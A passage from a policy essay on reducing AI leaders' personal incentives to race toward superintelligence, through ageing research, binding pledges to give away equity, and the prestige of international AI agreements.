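If personal stakes do make leaders take more risks, one option is to change those stakes instead of persuading leaders to ignore them. One proposal is to fund research on ageing so generously that treatments arrive before superintelligence does. Leaders who had expected to die soon would then have a long life to lose and less to gain from hurrying. Supporters suspect that treating ageing may be easier than making superintelligence safe.

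The main difficulty is time. New drugs often take ten years or more to get from the laboratory to patients, and a trial of whether a treatment extends life has to run until some participants have died. But Amodei's September warning concerned the next 6 to 12 months. The research might also rely on the most capable AI systems, which would give companies another reason to build them. Still, treatments for ageing would be valuable even if no leader is racing to build AI in order to live longer, so the money wouldn't be wasted.

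A less ambitious version would try to change what leaders expect. A slowdown in training more capable models needn't stop scientists from using existing ones to look for drugs. If an agreement to slow down came with a large medical programme based on existing models, an ageing leader would give up less by signing it. This would help only if the leader believed existing models could do much of the work of finding drugs.

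Money is easier to deal with, because people can give it away. Suppose the cautious leader's personal gain is again four times the public gain, with no personal loss. An irrevocable pledge to give away 80% of that gain would reduce it to 0.8 times the public gain, and the break-even risk would fall from 20% to 8.3%. This assumes the leader gets no satisfaction from the donations themselves.

Founders sometimes have good reason to keep their shares, because selling them could hand the company to less careful owners. This doesn't apply to Anthropic's founders, who could make their pledges binding now without losing control of the company. Sataua explains that a founder can give away 98% of their shares and still help decide how the founders' 50.1% of the votes are cast.

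Altman's experience suggests that giving up the money may not win much trust. He now thinks taking no shares was a mistake, and told *Vanity Fair* that not having equity was, weirdly, a "big trust-destroying thing". Most people don't think about the world that way, he said. The public might find it easier to trust a founder who has an ordinary salary and a modest shareholding than one who has no visible reward.

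Leaders could earn a place in history by showing restraint. Trump has often said that he deserves the Nobel Peace Prize, and an agreement with Xi that kept AI under control would give him a much stronger claim to it than a faster model would. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact would bring credit to Britain, which has little chance of leading the AI race. Greminger supports a similar global compact on extreme AI risk and argues in the GCSP article that rivals need only share a sense of threat to cooperate, as they have on the ozone layer.

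Prestige of this kind would appeal to a president who wants people to admire his country, but it would do little for one who needs his country to be ahead of every other. For an old leader, though, a treaty has an advantage over a treatment for ageing, because he could sign it and take the credit within a year.
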